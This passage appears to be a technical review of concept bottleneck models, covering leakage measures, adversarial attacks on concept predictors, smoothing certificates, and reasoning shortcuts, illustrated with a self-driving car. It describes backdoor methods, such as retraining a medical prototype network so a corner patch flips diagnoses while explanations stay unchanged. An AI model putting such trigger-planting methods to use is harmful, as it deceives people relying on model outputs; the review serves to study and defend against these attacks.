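Opsahl and Antun also showed that an attacker can exploit the exact size of soft values. Their algorithm changes an image in small steps that increase the error in the final prediction. At each step it finds concepts whose scores are close to the 0.5 threshold and cancels or reverses the pixel changes that would push those scores across it. The attack succeeds if the predicted class changes while every concept stays on the same side of the threshold. The car's log would then list the same concepts before and after the attack, even though the car behaved differently.

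Among correctly classified test images, the attack succeeded on 57.4% of bird photographs and on 35.5% and 26.6% of the pictures in two synthetic sets of geometric shapes. A standard attack that ignored the concepts met the same criterion on 16.2%, 31.4% and 22.5%, respectively. The bird result deserves less weight because the models had not learned the bird concepts well. They got 15 or more of the 112 concepts wrong on about half the photographs. On the synthetic pictures, where the models had learned the concepts, the new attack was only slightly more effective than the standard one, though both often succeeded.

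Although the paper's title refers to hybrid models, Opsahl and Antun ran the attack on ordinary bottleneck models with soft concepts. The attack works on these models because it keeps only the rounded concepts fixed, while f receives the values before rounding. If f received only the rounded values, the attack would be impossible, since f always gives the same output for the same input. In a hybrid, the attack would remain possible even with rounded concepts, because the attacker could change ψ(x) instead.

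### Measuring leakage

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly reduce a model's performance. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. By this measure, Mahinpei and colleagues' model with the missing sign had leakage of at least 15 percentage points.

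The same measure is useless on the standard bird dataset. The people who prepared the dataset gave all birds of a species the same 112 concept values, and Opsahl and Antun found that a simple model given the true values predicts the species with 100% accuracy. No classifier can exceed 100%, so the measure is zero for every model. Yet one of Havasi and colleagues' joint models predicted the right species for 82.1% of photographs while predicting all 112 concepts correctly for only 0.1%.

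Other measures use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes task leakage, where a predicted concept is more informative about the final label than the true concept is, from inter-concept leakage, where it is more informative about a different concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four architectures. An energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and labels fit together, had by far the lowest values, 0.0017 and 0.0000, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore evidence that the decision depends on the named concepts only if f has no other input.

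In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) measured how much a model's internal concept values reveal beyond their labels. They left some known attributes off the concept list, then trained one classifier to predict a hidden attribute from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's concept values. The second classifier's improvement over the first measures the extra information. On MPI3D, a dataset of simple objects, the values in an ordinary bottleneck model removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about the hidden attribute, compared with 35.0% for a network trained without concepts. On the bird dataset, both figures were 3.8%. By this measure, the energy-based model often leaked as much as a network without concepts, or more.

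### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to give f hard concepts. Another is to train f independently on the annotated concepts, so that it never learns to use the exact size of g's outputs. Havasi and colleagues compared both with ordinary soft models on the bird dataset. As before, λ is the weight that joint training gives to concept errors.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
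|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model predicts the concepts one at a time, using earlier predictions to make later ones, so it can learn, for example, that two wing colours rarely occur together. With this model, hard concepts scored only one percentage point below the best soft model, while soft concepts with independent training scored almost ten points below it. The comparison somewhat favours the hard models because they trained for longer and used a two-layer network as their decision layer, while the soft models used a linear one.

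The birds are an easy case, because their concepts determine the species completely. Hard models lose more accuracy relative to soft ones when the concept list is incomplete. When Almudévar and colleagues gave their models only some of the bird attributes, the ordinary soft model reached 77.6% accuracy and the autoregressive hard one 75.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, the figures were 73.8% and 68.9%. On MPI3D, where the listed concepts give little information about the shape the model has to identify, they were 99.9% and 24.2%. Nearly all of the soft model's success on MPI3D depended on information that its concept labels don't cover.

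Almudévar and colleagues' remedy keeps the values continuous but adds a training penalty for anything in a concept value that the true label can't predict. At its strongest setting, the penalty reduced measured leakage on MPI3D to 0.0% and accuracy to 24.9%. On CIFAR-10 it reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and accuracy fell to 70.5%. They argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against the method, because it came from unlisted information. This explains the loss, but a manufacturer would still have a less accurate system.

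A side-channel is a compromise. Havasi and colleagues added one, with up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no values, to a hard model with an incomplete concept list, and the model's accuracy matched that of the soft joint model. The side-channel keeps the extra information separate, so an operator can switch it off, but the model then loses the accuracy it provided.

### Which remedies restore the predicted-concept claim

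Neither independent training nor a leakage penalty restores the guarantee that the car brakes whenever g reports both concepts as present. Independent training could produce the layer with the threshold of 1.2, because that layer fits all four combinations of annotated values perfectly, and the car would still drive on when the concept values are 0.55 and 0.60. With a leakage penalty, f still receives continuous values, and the penalty acts only on average over the training images.

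Thresholding restores the claim if f receives only the rounded values. The readings 0.55 and 0.60 both round to 1, their sum is 2, and the car brakes. The proof at the corners then covers every input f can receive, whether or not g uses some of its yes-or-no values as a code.

Havasi and colleagues' "hard" models draw many sets of yes-or-no values at random according to g's probabilities and average f's answers over them, rather than rounding each probability. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60 drawn independently, both values are 1 in 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of the draws. The averaged probability of braking is therefore 33%, so a system that picks the likelier action doesn't brake. In this design, the proof at the corners guarantees braking only when the product of the two probabilities exceeds one half, for example when both are above about 0.71.

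The other way to restore the claim is to prove the rule over the whole continuous range, including the range of any bypass. This needs no change to g and does not reduce accuracy if f already passes. If f fails, the engineers have to adjust or retrain it until it satisfies the rule, and apparently no one has published a measurement of how much accuracy that loses.

A full-range proof also makes the dispute about whether leakage is always bad less important. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are almost always incomplete in practice, that accurate models therefore need some leakage, and that the leakage is benign if the model still responds correctly when a person supplies the true concepts. An engineer can accept this argument for a safety rule as long as the proof covers every value that f can receive. Suppose f provably brakes whenever r is at least 0.5. Leaked information can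 still affect what the car does when g's output indicates no red light, and the concept names won't fully explain those decisions, but it can't stop f from braking when g's output indicates a red light.

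## Adversarial attacks on the concept predictor

Rounding the concepts, or proving the rule over the whole range of scores, guarantees that the car brakes whenever g outputs r = 1. An attacker can still make the car run a red light by changing the image slightly so that g outputs r = 0. If there is no car in front, f receives (0, 0) and drives on. The theorem "red light predicted implies brake" still holds, because g has not predicted a red light.

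Attackers can have several aims. Some change the concepts but keep the final label, which misleads anyone who reads the concepts as an explanation. Others change both, as in the example of the red light. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, later produces an output the attacker chose. Opsahl and Antun's attack changes the label while the rounded concepts stay fixed. It exploits leakage, and rounding the concepts stops it.

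Experiments also differ in what the attacker can change, which may be the pixels, the input to an image generator, or the concept vector. Someone outside the car can affect only the pixels, so applying results about generators and concept vectors to the car requires further argument.

### Changing the concepts while the label stays the same

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, carried out what they call the first systematic study of attacks on concept bottlenecks. Their attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that

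- makes g(x + δ) differ as much as possible from g(x);
- changes no pixel by more than a limit ε;
- leaves the final label the same.

The search changes all the pixels in many small steps, each pushing the targeted concept scores in the desired direction while keeping the original label's score high. An erasure attack removes a concept the model had detected, an introduction attack adds concepts it had not detected, and a confounding attack does both. In one example, the attacker raises the value for bone spurs in a knee x-ray while the predicted severity of arthritis stays the same. A doctor might then prescribe drugs or surgery for bone spurs that don't exist.

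They attacked models for the bird photographs and knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used, and for handwritten digits with 12 concepts, such as "contains a curved line". They took 500 random test images from each dataset and skipped those on which the model already had the wrong label or poor concept predictions. These are the shares of targeted concepts that the erasure attack removed:

| Training | Digits | Birds | Knees |
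|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Hybrid training fits g alone for the first half of the run and then fits g and f together. The knee concepts are continuous, so an attack on one of them counted as successful if it changed the value by more than 2.

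An ordinary attack that ignored the concepts erased 4%, 1% and 0% of them in the joint models, so a manufacturer who tested only with ordinary attacks would have missed this weakness almost entirely.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, probably because it ties them to the label through spurious correlations. The erasure results fit this, but their attempt to disturb all the knee concepts at once does not. It moved the average value by 1.06 in the sequential model and by only 0.57 in the joint one.

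The size of the changes to the images is also unclear. The limit ε was 0.2 for birds, 30 for digits and 10 for knees. The method requires every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, so these limits can't all be on that scale, and the paper doesn't explain the units. If the limit for birds is a fifth of the pixel range, it is about 25 times the 2/255 used to test α,β-CROWN on small photographs, and people could probably see the change. With a limit of 0.4, the attack erased 99% of the targeted bird concepts in the joint model.

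### Adversarial training of the concepts

The defence in the last two rows of the table is adversarial training. For each training image, the program searches among slightly altered versions for the one on which g makes the largest concept error. It then trains the model on that version too, with the original annotations, so that g learns to give the same concepts for both.

The attacks succeeded far less often against hybrid models with adversarial training, but these models were less accurate. On the birds, species error rose from 19% in the joint model to 28% in the hybrid model, and concept error from 13% to 18%. On the knees, the error in severity rose from 0.38 to 0.45, while the concept error fell slightly. For a car, a predictor that is harder to attack but misses more red lights in ordinary driving may well be worse overall.

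The defence also comes with no guarantee. A failed attack shows only that this search found no harmful change within this limit. A better search might find one, and when Sinha and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.5, the original search erased 36% of concepts in the defended bird model. The 1% success rate on the knee data is therefore a lower bound on how vulnerable the model is, whereas a sound verifier would give an upper bound.

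### The same network with and without a bottleneck

Those experiments compare bottleneck models with one another, so they don't show whether an ordinary network would have done better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Interpretable but Fragile*. They built a post-hoc bottleneck model on a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by fitting concept scores to its frozen internal representation. They tested both models on 200 bird species and on the ten classes of RIVAL-10, the dataset that Mangal and colleagues used.

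They changed the input to an image generator instead of changing pixels. A generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. Theirs also had a middle layer of named concepts, 15 for birds and 18 for RIVAL-10. They could alter an image either by adding noise to its latent code or by switching concepts on and off before the generator drew the picture. This "concept space" belongs to the generator and is separate from the concept values of the bottleneck model under test.

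Zhang and colleagues kept only generated images on which the bottleneck model and the ordinary network agreed, and counted how often a random change made each model predict a different class. On the birds, the bottleneck model changed its answer slightly more often at every setting. With the weakest latent noise, it did so on 31.4% of images, compared with 27.1% for the ordinary network. With five concepts switched, the figures were 80.1% and 77.7%. After they corrected for testing nine settings, only the five-concept difference remained statistically significant. Even that is weak evidence, because the test used five random samples from the same pool of images, and the samples could overlap. On RIVAL-10, neither model changed its answer on more than about 6% of images.

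A changed answer isn't always a mistake. If the generator redraws a bird with five different features, it may have drawn a different species. Likewise, g should change its output when someone edits the red light out of a picture. The switching rates therefore measure the models' sensitivity, only part of which is error.

Deliberate attacks gave a different picture. Zhang and colleagues used a standard gradient-based attack on the bird models and measured how often each model kept its original answer:

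| What the attacker changes | Size of change | Ordinary network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

They conclude that the bottleneck makes a model more robust to attacks in latent space and less robust to attacks in concept space. The latent-space advantage in this table is substantial, but in concept space the ordinary network does better by only three points at the larger size. That is six images if the sample was 200, as it was elsewhere in the paper. The table gives no margin of error, and one attack on one dataset can't support a general rule. Random latent noise also affected the bottleneck model slightly more than the ordinary one, so "more robust in latent space" is too broad a summary. The noise and attack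 results are compatible, because random noise samples typical changes while an attack looks for the worst one.

When Zhang and colleagues made RIVAL-10 harder by adding ten classes that resemble the original ones, the bottleneck did better under moderate latent noise, changing its prediction on 6.1% of images compared with 8.0% for the ResNet-50. They suggest that bottlenecks are especially useful when classes are similar. But when they repeated the test with DenseNet-161, the bottleneck did worse, changing its prediction on 9.95% of images compared with 6.68% for the ordinary network. So the advantage seems to depend on the underlying network at least as much as on the similarity of the classes.

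These results cover only generated images and post-hoc bottlenecks. Zhang and colleagues say that real photographs and models trained end to end may behave differently, and that their tests don't replace attacks on pixels.

### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also computed guarantees using randomized smoothing, which runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. A small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so a class that wins by a large margin must still win after the change.

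For noise in the latent code, suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B. The result of the vote cannot change for any change to the latent code of length up to

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.13. The true shares are unknown, so the program estimates them from 1,000 noisy copies and uses cautious bounds, which makes the certificate valid with at least 95% confidence.

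At σ = 0.1, the smoothed ordinary network matched the reference label on 81.7% of the bird images, with an average certified radius of 0.103. The smoothed bottleneck model matched it on 77.2%, with an average radius of 0.092. On the original ten classes of RIVAL-10, the two models had practically identical results.

The version for concepts switches each of the generator's concepts with some probability, say 10%, before each vote. Suppose an attacker switches one concept. The share of noisy copies with that concept at its original value then falls from 90% to 10%. Take a class with 95% of the votes. In the worst case, it won all the copies with the original value (90% of the total) and half of the rest (5%). After the attack, these two groups make up 10% and 45% of the copies, so the class still wins with 55% of the votes. If it had started with 94%, the same calculation would leave it with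 46%, and it might lose. If all the other votes go to a single rival, the winner needs more than about 94.4% to guarantee that one switched concept doesn't change the result.

At a 10% switching probability, almost no bird image had a guarantee against even one switched concept. The certificate covered an average of 0.002 switched concepts for the ordinary network and 0.001 for the bottleneck model. On RIVAL-10, the average was about 1.8 for both models.

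A smoothing certificate is a perturbation claim with a small chance of error, much closer to a proof than what adversarial training provides. But it applies only to the voting version of the model, so the car would have to run that version, which needs many evaluations per image. The certificate also measures distance inside a generator, so it doesn't cover images that the generator cannot produce. An attacker who alters the pixels of a real photograph will usually create such an image.

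### Why earlier studies seem to disagree

According to Zhang and colleagues, Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found that bottleneck models, especially sequentially trained ones, stayed more accurate than end-to-end networks under weak and moderate attacks. Sinha and colleagues found that concepts are easy to manipulate. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two studies measured different things.

Rasheed and colleagues counted correct final labels. Sinha and colleagues looked only for changes that left the final label alone, so their success rates don't measure how fragile labels are. A model could easily do well on the first test and badly on the second. If the label predictor f tolerates a few wrong concepts, its labels are harder to change, but an attacker can also erase several concepts, and so alter the explanation, without changing the label.

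This distinction helps settle the question more than the new experiments do. The experiments do not use pixel attacks or sequentially trained bottlenecks, so they do not repeat either of the earlier studies.

For the car, the right measure depends on the claim. A claim about braking under perturbation requires only that the output be stable, so it can hold even if g mistakes a red light for a car. An investigator who reads the log after a crash needs r and k to be stable too. A model that passes the kind of test Rasheed and colleagues use could still log false values for r and k.

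### Attacks on the concept vector itself

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studies an attacker who changes the input to f directly. For a linear f, the smallest change that makes class b overtake class a has length

m / |w_a − w_b|,

where m is the margin by which a leads and w_a and w_b are the weights of the two classes. The car's three-concept layer, which brakes when 2r + 4k − 2n − 1 > 0, gives an example. With a red light and nothing else, the sum is 1. The weights (2, 4, −2) have length √24, or about 4.9, so a step of about 0.20 is enough to stop the car from braking.

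But this step would lower k to about −0.17, and g cannot output a negative probability. If the values have to stay between 0 and 1, the shortest step has length 0.35 and ends at r = 0.75 and n = 0.25. The formula doesn't include these limits, so it can make a model look easier to attack than it is.

The larger difficulty is the threat model, because someone who can write to the concept vector has already broken into the car's computer and could set r to 0 or send "drive on" straight to the brakes. Sridhar must therefore connect steps in concept space to changes in pixels, and uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that changing the image by a distance d never moves the concept vector by more than L × d. An attacker who has to move the concepts by a distance s must then change the image by at least s/L.

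That bound is correct, but Sridhar gives no value for L, and L can be very large for a deep network. If L were 1,000, a required step of 14.3 in concept space would guarantee only that the image has to change by at least 0.0143. Sridhar's stronger theorem, that a larger concept change needs a correspondingly larger change to the image, is false. Suppose one concept moves as much as its pixel does, and another moves one hundredth as much as its pixel. Moving the first concept by 1 takes a pixel change of 1, but moving the second by 0.5 takes a change of 50.

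Sridhar's defence adds a training term that rewards large distances to the decision boundary. The test used 15 bird species and 312 concepts. According to the abstract, the defence raised the required step from 0.46 to over 4,200 and kept accuracy within 2.2% of the original, but these figures come from different models. The model with a step of about 4,250 was 61.6% accurate, compared with 72.2% without the defence. The model with 70.2% accuracy had a step of 14.3.

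A shortest step of 4,250 is impossible, because two vectors with 312 entries between 0 and 1 are never more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. A model with 61.6% accuracy on 15 species can't give every photograph the same answer, so a step of at most 17.7 from any photograph's concept vector reaches one with a different answer. The reported step is probably so long because the paper's main algorithm looks for a step after which all the other species have exactly the same score, just below the target. Such a step can be far longer than the shortest one that changes the answer.

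### When the decision layer is an exact program

In some systems f is a program that people wrote, so training does not alter it. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) tests such systems using Scallop, a tool for training a neural network through a set of logical rules. In one task, a network reads several handwritten digits and a program adds them up. In another, a network predicts the shape, margin and texture of a leaf, and rules determine the species. The paper compares each system with a purely neural one that has the same underlying network. The attacker knows everything about the model, including the rules.

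The rules helped in some tasks but not all. Richards and colleagues found the clearest advantage where the task involved known operations such as addition and the input was large, because purely neural models struggle to learn those operations reliably. On the leaf task, pixel changes of up to 0.03 eliminated all of the models' accuracy, so the researchers lowered the limit to about 0.007 to measure any differences. The leaf rules worked as written during these attacks, but the network gave them the wrong shape, margin or texture.

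They also found that neurosymbolic models that had learned a shortcut, reaching the right answers through the wrong intermediate symbols, were easier to attack than models that hadn't, even when both were equally accurate on normal images. If this holds more widely, engineers can't assume wrong concepts are harmless just because the final labels are right.

### Hidden triggers

Backdoors have had more attention in prototype networks, which are also meant to be interpretable. A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the stored bird parts in three such models with parts of cars. After they retrained the last layers, the best of the three still classified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before. In another model, the explanation for one of its answers matched a bird's eye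 to a headlight.

They argue that this manipulation can't work on a concept bottleneck, because training ties each concept to human annotations. The argument is reasonable for models trained on annotated concepts, but weaker when a language model proposes the concepts and another model scores the images. Baniecki and Biecek name concept generation and labelling as possible targets for attack.

They also planted backdoors in prototype networks for medical images. They retrained a model on copies of its training images with a small patch added in one corner and the diagnosis reversed, while penalising any change in the explanation. In one skin-lesion model, the patch then changed the diagnosis in 91.0% of cases, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. The displayed explanation barely changed.

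Such a disguise is harder in a bottleneck model. If f receives only rounded concepts, a trigger that changes the output must also change a concept, and the log records that change. Baniecki and Biecek likewise expect that people would discover a backdoor more easily by comparing named concepts with the image. But a person has to make that comparison, and in a moving car nobody does so in time to brake.

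An attacker could instead hide the trigger in the concepts. If someone adds false training records in which red and green lights appear together and the action is labelled "drive on", the trained f may output "drive on" for that combination, as the car's three-concept layer does. Verifying f defends against this attack, because the proof fails on that combination whatever the attacker did to the training data. But the check finds only triggers that break a stated rule. In a bird classifier with 112 concepts, nobody has written down which species should follow from every combination, so a planted one could easily go unnoticed.

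Voting can limit the damage in such cases. An engineer can divide the concepts into separate groups, train one decision layer on each group, and let the layers vote. A trigger of t concepts can affect at most t layers. Each affected layer can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two, so if the winner leads by more than 2t votes, adding the trigger to the concept vector doesn't change the result. This guarantee covers only triggers of limited size, and it doesn't ensure that the winning answer was right.

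Neither the check of f nor the vote protects against a trigger in the image. A patch on a traffic light can change any number of g's outputs at once, so no small t bounds how many change. If an attacker has trained g to output r = 0 whenever the patch is in the image, every row of the table still passes.

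## Whether a concept output means what its label says

A concept predictor can also be wrong without being attacked, and tests of braking and stability may both miss the error. Suppose g outputs r = 1 for a car in front and k = 1 for a red light. The labels are swapped, but f brakes if either value is 1, so it still brakes in exactly the scenes where it should. The swapped predictor is also as stable as the correct one, because swapping the outputs doesn't change how far either one moves when pixels change. Any perturbation claim about braking that holds with the correct predictor also holds with the swapped one.

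The swapped predictor lacks grounding, which is the match between a concept output and what its label names in the scene. For r, grounding means that throughout the operating domain, r = 1 if and only if a red light faces the car.

Poor grounding causes trouble when anything other than the braking rule uses the concept values. For example, after the car stops behind a parked van, its log lists a red light. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a more dangerous example. A car learns to stop for pedestrians and red lights, but its predictor reports pedestrians as red lights. Engineers then reuse the predictor in an autonomous ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, so the ambulance doesn't stop for pedestrians. This would happen even if the ambulance's decision layer were provably correct.

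### Counting the wrong predictors

It is possible to count how many wrong predictors would make the car brake correctly. Assume that g's output depends only on whether there is a red light and whether there is a car in front, and that all four combinations occur. A predictor is then a map from true pairs to predicted pairs. For each true pair, these predictions keep the braking decision right:

| True pair (red light, car in front) | Predicted pairs (r, k) that f handles correctly |
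|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |

That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, only one of which is intended. The other 26 include the swap and a predictor that outputs (1, 1) whenever at least one concept is present.

Now suppose the car must also show a dashboard warning exactly when there is a red light, and that the warning displays r. Getting both outputs right forces r to be correct in every scene. It also forces k to be correct when there is no red light, because braking then depends only on k. When the light is red, k can still be 0 or 1, which leaves two choices for (1, 0) and two for (1, 1), or 4 maps in total. Three of them are wrong, and they differ from the intended map only in the value of k at red lights.

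If f is learned too, more maps g are compatible with correct braking. When f is unrestricted, g only has to give empty roads a different output from the other scenes, and 4 × 3³ = 108 maps do that. Proving that f computes "r or k" therefore helps a little with grounding, since it excludes 81 of the 108 for any car that brakes correctly.

### The formal definition and its conditions

Marconato and colleagues study neurosymbolic predictors, in which a network predicts concepts and given logical rules turn them into labels. Usually only the labels are available for training. They define a reasoning shortcut as a concept predictor that meets two conditions:

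- it makes the training labels as probable as any setting of its weights could make them;
- its distribution over concepts, given an image, differs from the true one.

More training on the same objective can't correct a predictor that has learned a shortcut, because the predictor already does as well as possible on that objective. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives the example of a system that learns to add two handwritten digits. If the training images show only the pairs 0 and 6, or 2 and 8, the network can get every sum right while misreading every digit, taking the first pair as 3 and 3 and the second as 5 and 5.

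The count for the car is an instance of a theorem by Marconato and colleagues. Write t for a vector of true concept values, α(t) for the prediction and β for the rule that turns concepts into a label. The number of deterministic predictors that fit the labels perfectly is the number of maps α such that

β(α(t)) = β(t) for every t that occurs in the data.

The intended map always fits, so if more than one map fits, shortcuts exist. For methods that use probabilistic logic, every mixture of two fitting maps is also optimal in principle, although a given architecture may not be able to represent it.

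The theorem assumes that the true concepts determine the label and that the image determines the true concepts. The second assumption often fails on a road. If a lorry hides the traffic light, no predictor can work out r from the photograph, and the count no longer applies.

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective and the architecture of the predictor. Changing any of them changes the car's count:

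| Training set-up | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| Braking labels only | 27 |
| Braking labels only, with no scene that has both a red light and a car | 36 |
| A second task whose answer is r | 4 |
| Annotated concepts for scenes with a red light and no car | 9 |
| An objective that forces different true pairs to get different predictions | 6 |
| A predictor whose r depends only on the light and whose k depends only on the car | 1 |

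In the second row, nothing in training constrains the prediction for a red light and a car together, so that pair has four options instead of three. One of the four is (0, 0), which makes the self-driving car drive on. The fifth row corresponds to training the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which it can't do if two different scenes have the same concept values.

The predictor in the last row is not a complete solution, because engineers can build it only when the inputs are already separate. In the addition task, each digit has its own picture, so each can have its own network. A road photograph contains the light and the car together, so engineers would already need to know where each is to keep its pixels from affecting the output for the other.

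### How well the remedies work

Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts even with large, unbiased datasets, and conclude that no remedy works everywhere. Andolfi and Giunchiglia add that remedies without concept labels, such as reconstruction, fail on harder tasks. Their method uses very few labels. For each concept, the network averages its internal representations of the labelled examples to get a prototype. It then assigns a new image to concepts according to how close the image's representation is to each prototype. Training on the rules can still move the representations, but the prototypes tie them to examples a person has labelled.

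They tested this with DeepProbLog, a system that trains a network through probabilistic logical rules. They measured the average F1 score across the concepts, which penalises both missed and false detections. With one labelled example per concept, it rose from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits and from 25% to 94% on a task with geometric patterns.

The theory behind the method assumes that all images of a concept already lie nearest to the same prototype, although that prototype may have the wrong name. If this holds, one correct label is enough to name the whole cluster. Handwritten digits nearly meet this condition. Images of red lights at night, in low sun and behind a wet windscreen may well form several clusters, and a label in one wouldn't name the others. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on dashcam images, but the figures above come from artificial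 tasks.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that designing effective remedies without a large annotation cost is still an open problem.

### Deciding whether the rules fix the meaning

Listing maps by hand works for two concepts but not for a hundred. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) automate this in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. The program takes a list of network outputs, a list of labels and a set of constraints on which output may have which label, and checks whether the intended assignment is the only one that satisfies the constraints.

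In their example, four outputs n₀ to n₃ should stand for the digits 0 to 3, and training supplies two facts: n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. The intended assignment (0, 1, 2, 3) fits, but so does (0, 2, 1, 3), and eight assignments fit altogether. Adding the constraint n₁ = 1 leaves two of the eight, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0). (The paper gives four, which is the number when two outputs may share a digit.)

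Takemura and colleagues prove that checking only for swaps, the most obvious kind of shortcut, isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each output to be one more than the previous one, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Then (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy the constraints, although no swap of two digits turns one into another.

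Deciding whether the intended assignment is unique is coNP-complete. Anyone shown a second valid assignment can check it quickly, but no known method quickly confirms in every case that none exists. Counting the valid assignments is #P-complete, and finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes the wrong ones is NP-hard. The repair program therefore adds constraints greedily and finishes in at most as many steps as there are wrong assignments. The number of labels needed from a person grows only logarithmically in favourable cases, but in the worst case someone has to label every output on which the valid assignments disagree.

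The analysis assumes that the rules are explicit and that the intended assignment satisfies them. By default, it covers only one-to-one assignments. For the car, requiring each of the four true pairs to get a different predicted pair reduces the 27 maps to 6.

Takemura and colleagues argue that restricting the search to one-to-one assignments loses nothing when the answer is "unique", but this is true only if the search for alternatives included assignments that aren't one-to-one. For example, if two outputs can each be labeled 0 or 1, and the only constraint is that the first is no larger than the second, then (0, 1) is the only one-to-one solution, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) also satisfy the constraint. The program can search without the restriction, and an engineer who wants a guarantee about grounding should use that mode.

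If the intended assignment is unique, a network that satisfies every constraint can't have misnamed its outputs systematically. But uniqueness is a property of the constraints, and it doesn't guarantee that the trained network g will satisfy them on the next photograph.

### Right label, wrong part of the image

The concept bottlenecks that Koh and colleagues trained avoid most of this because annotators labelled every concept. If the labels cover all four combinations for the car, only the intended map fits them. But the count relies on the assumption that g's output depends only on the true pair, and a real g computes its output from pixels. It can match every annotation and still get r from something other than the light. For example, most training photographs of red lights may also show a queue of waiting cars. A predictor that recognises queues would score well on similar photographs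 but miss a red light on an empty road.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) develops measures of this problem, following work on spurious concept correlations by Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) and others. It defines a concept's local region as a smallest set of pixels that determines the concept. A predictor respects locality if changes outside this region don't affect its output for that concept.

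The most severe measure lets an attacker change everything outside the concept's region and records how far the concept value moves, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test pictures were simple, with a triangle or a square at each of several places, and the shapes were independent of each other. The models predicted every concept and every final label correctly. Even so, the average movement was at least 0.4 for every model, and above 0.9 for all those with seven layers. Depth mattered more than the number of weights. Adversarial training left the average between 0.6 and 0.9.

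These numbers are worst cases, and in the main version of the test the attacker could give the outside pixels any value at all. A milder test covers part of the picture with a black patch. If g uses the right region, covering the part that a concept names should change its value a lot, and covering an unrelated part should hardly change it. Raman and colleagues measured these average changes:

| Images | Model | Named part covered | Unrelated part covered |
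|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | Probabilistic | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and probabilistic ones use a distribution over vectors. Label-free models need no concept annotations.

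On the shapes, the ordinary model passes this test, even though an unrestricted attacker could move its concept values by the full range. So a bad worst-case score doesn't mean that a model uses the wrong region on normal pictures. The bird results are more worrying, because it made almost no difference which part the patch covered. In one photograph, the model still predicted the colour of the tail after the patch had hidden it. Raman and colleagues explain that the model inferred the colour from the head and body. This is easy because all birds of a species have the same concept annotations in the dataset, so a predictor that recognises the species from its head can predict the other concepts too.

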